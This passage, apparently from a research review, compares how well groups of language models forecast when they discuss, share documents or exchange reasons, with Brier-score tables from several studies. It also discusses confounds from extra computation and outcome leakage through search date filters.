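| Average of separate forecasts | 62.9% | 0.184 |
| Average after discussion | 64.0% | 0.176 |
| Polymarket | 68.4% | 0.165 |

The favourites won 35 of the 44 events (80%), so adding 1.1 points to every forecast would have improved the Brier score by about 0.004, roughly half the gain from discussion. About 70% of the total gain came from the 12 group winners. Discussion raised the favourite's probability in all 12 groups, and 11 of those favourites won.

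Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found no significant difference between the discussion groups and the market (p = 0.26) and describe them as equally accurate. That is impressive for models that knew little more than the teams' names. But the remaining gap of 0.011 between the groups and the market was larger than the gain from discussion, and 44 events are too few to rule out a real difference. Gemini alone again did better than the mixed groups.

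### Stronger models and a test with copies

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested larger models on 202 Metaculus questions. The models in each group of three forecast separately, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others contained three copies of one model. Members of a group received either the same background notes or different ones.

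| Group | Median forecast's Brier score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, same notes | 0.162 → 0.153 | 0.014 |
| Different models, different notes | 0.153 → 0.145 | 0.26 |
| Copies, same notes | 0.171 → 0.177 | 0.12 |
| Copies, different notes | 0.169 → 0.170 | 0.90 |

Only one of the four changes was significant, and correcting for four tests would raise its p-value to about 0.056. The contrast between mixed groups and copies is stronger evidence. Their changes differed by about 0.016 when all the models had the same notes, which is nearly three times the standard error by a rough calculation. A different model seems to have contributed something that another copy could not, even without new documents.

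Different notes had no clear extra benefit. But the notes had not significantly improved the first forecasts either, so the groups may have had little useful information to share.

### Separating documents, numbers and reasons

In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) make the clearest attempt to separate all three sources. They gave 375 Polymarket questions to three copies of GPT-5.4 mini, with up to 30 documents per question. All three copies read the most relevant half of the documents, and the researchers divided the other half among them. For a question with 30 documents, each copy read 15 shared documents and five of its own.

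| Procedure | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Different documents, no exchange | 0.206 |
| Different documents, numbers exchanged | 0.211 |
| Different documents, numbers and reasons exchanged | 0.178 |
| Same documents, numbers and reasons exchanged | 0.193 |
| Different documents, with an extra round of exchange | 0.196 |

The gain here came from sharing reasons, since exchanging numbers alone brought none. A copy that sees only "60%" can't tell whether the other copy has a new fact or has interpreted a shared one differently. If the other copy explains that the regulator has asked for another trial, the first can judge how much that matters.

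Li, Tao and colleagues give a formula for why different documents should help. If a share ρ of the weight in each forecast error comes from the common documents and the rest from private ones, the correlation between two forecasters' errors is

r = ρ²A / (ρ²A + (1 − ρ)²B)

Here A is the error variance from the common documents and B is the error variance from the private ones. With equal variances and ρ = 0.5, the correlation is 0.5, and averaging three forecasts should remove a third of their error variance. In practice, the copies with different documents scored 0.206 before any exchange, no better than the 0.201 from a simple prompt to one copy. The formula assumes that private errors are unrelated and leaves out the loss from each copy reading fewer documents.

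The best result overstates the usual gain. Over three runs, the average score improved from 0.208 to 0.189, and the scores after exchange had a standard deviation of 0.009. The difference in score between reading different documents and reading identical ones could therefore be chance. The benefit of adding reasons is better supported, though that comparison included only one run without reasons. The final forecast gave more weight to copies with extreme probabilities, and with equal weights the score worsened from 0.178 to 0.196.

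DeepSeek-V3.2 also improved, from 0.184 to 0.163, and Llama 4 Scout improved from 0.209 to 0.204. Apparently, copies of the same model can improve one another's results when they are given different material.

### Extra computation and leaked answers

A second pass with documents or discussion also uses more computation, which can improve a forecast by itself. In *FutureSim*, GPT-5.5 became more accurate as its reasoning setting rose, up to the second-highest level. At that level it also made many more searches and other tool calls, so the improvement may have come from longer reasoning, more evidence, or both.

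The discussion experiments control for some of this. They compare each group's final answer with the average or median of its first answers, which removes the benefit of combining those answers. Groups of copies control for the extra rounds, and exchanging only numbers controls for being asked again. None of these comparisons gives a single strong model the same total amount of text to read and write. That test matters because one model working alone beat the mixed groups in all three tests by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues described above.

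To test the effect of adding documents, an experimenter could save a first forecast and continue from it in several separate conversations. One would add nothing, another an irrelevant article, and a third a relevant article of the same length. Others would add a second model's forecast, with or without its reasons. Any improvement after the irrelevant article would come from the extra pass rather than from new information.

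The relevant article must also date from before the outcome. Tao, Li and Fan repeated their searches for 60 questions after the events, using the search services' date filters to exclude later pages. Even with its filter on, one service returned results that all but stated the outcome for 92% of the questions. Gemini's Brier score was 0.080 with those results and 0.224 with results saved before the events. An experimenter who relied on the filter would have credited the model with forecasting events whose outcomes it had already read.
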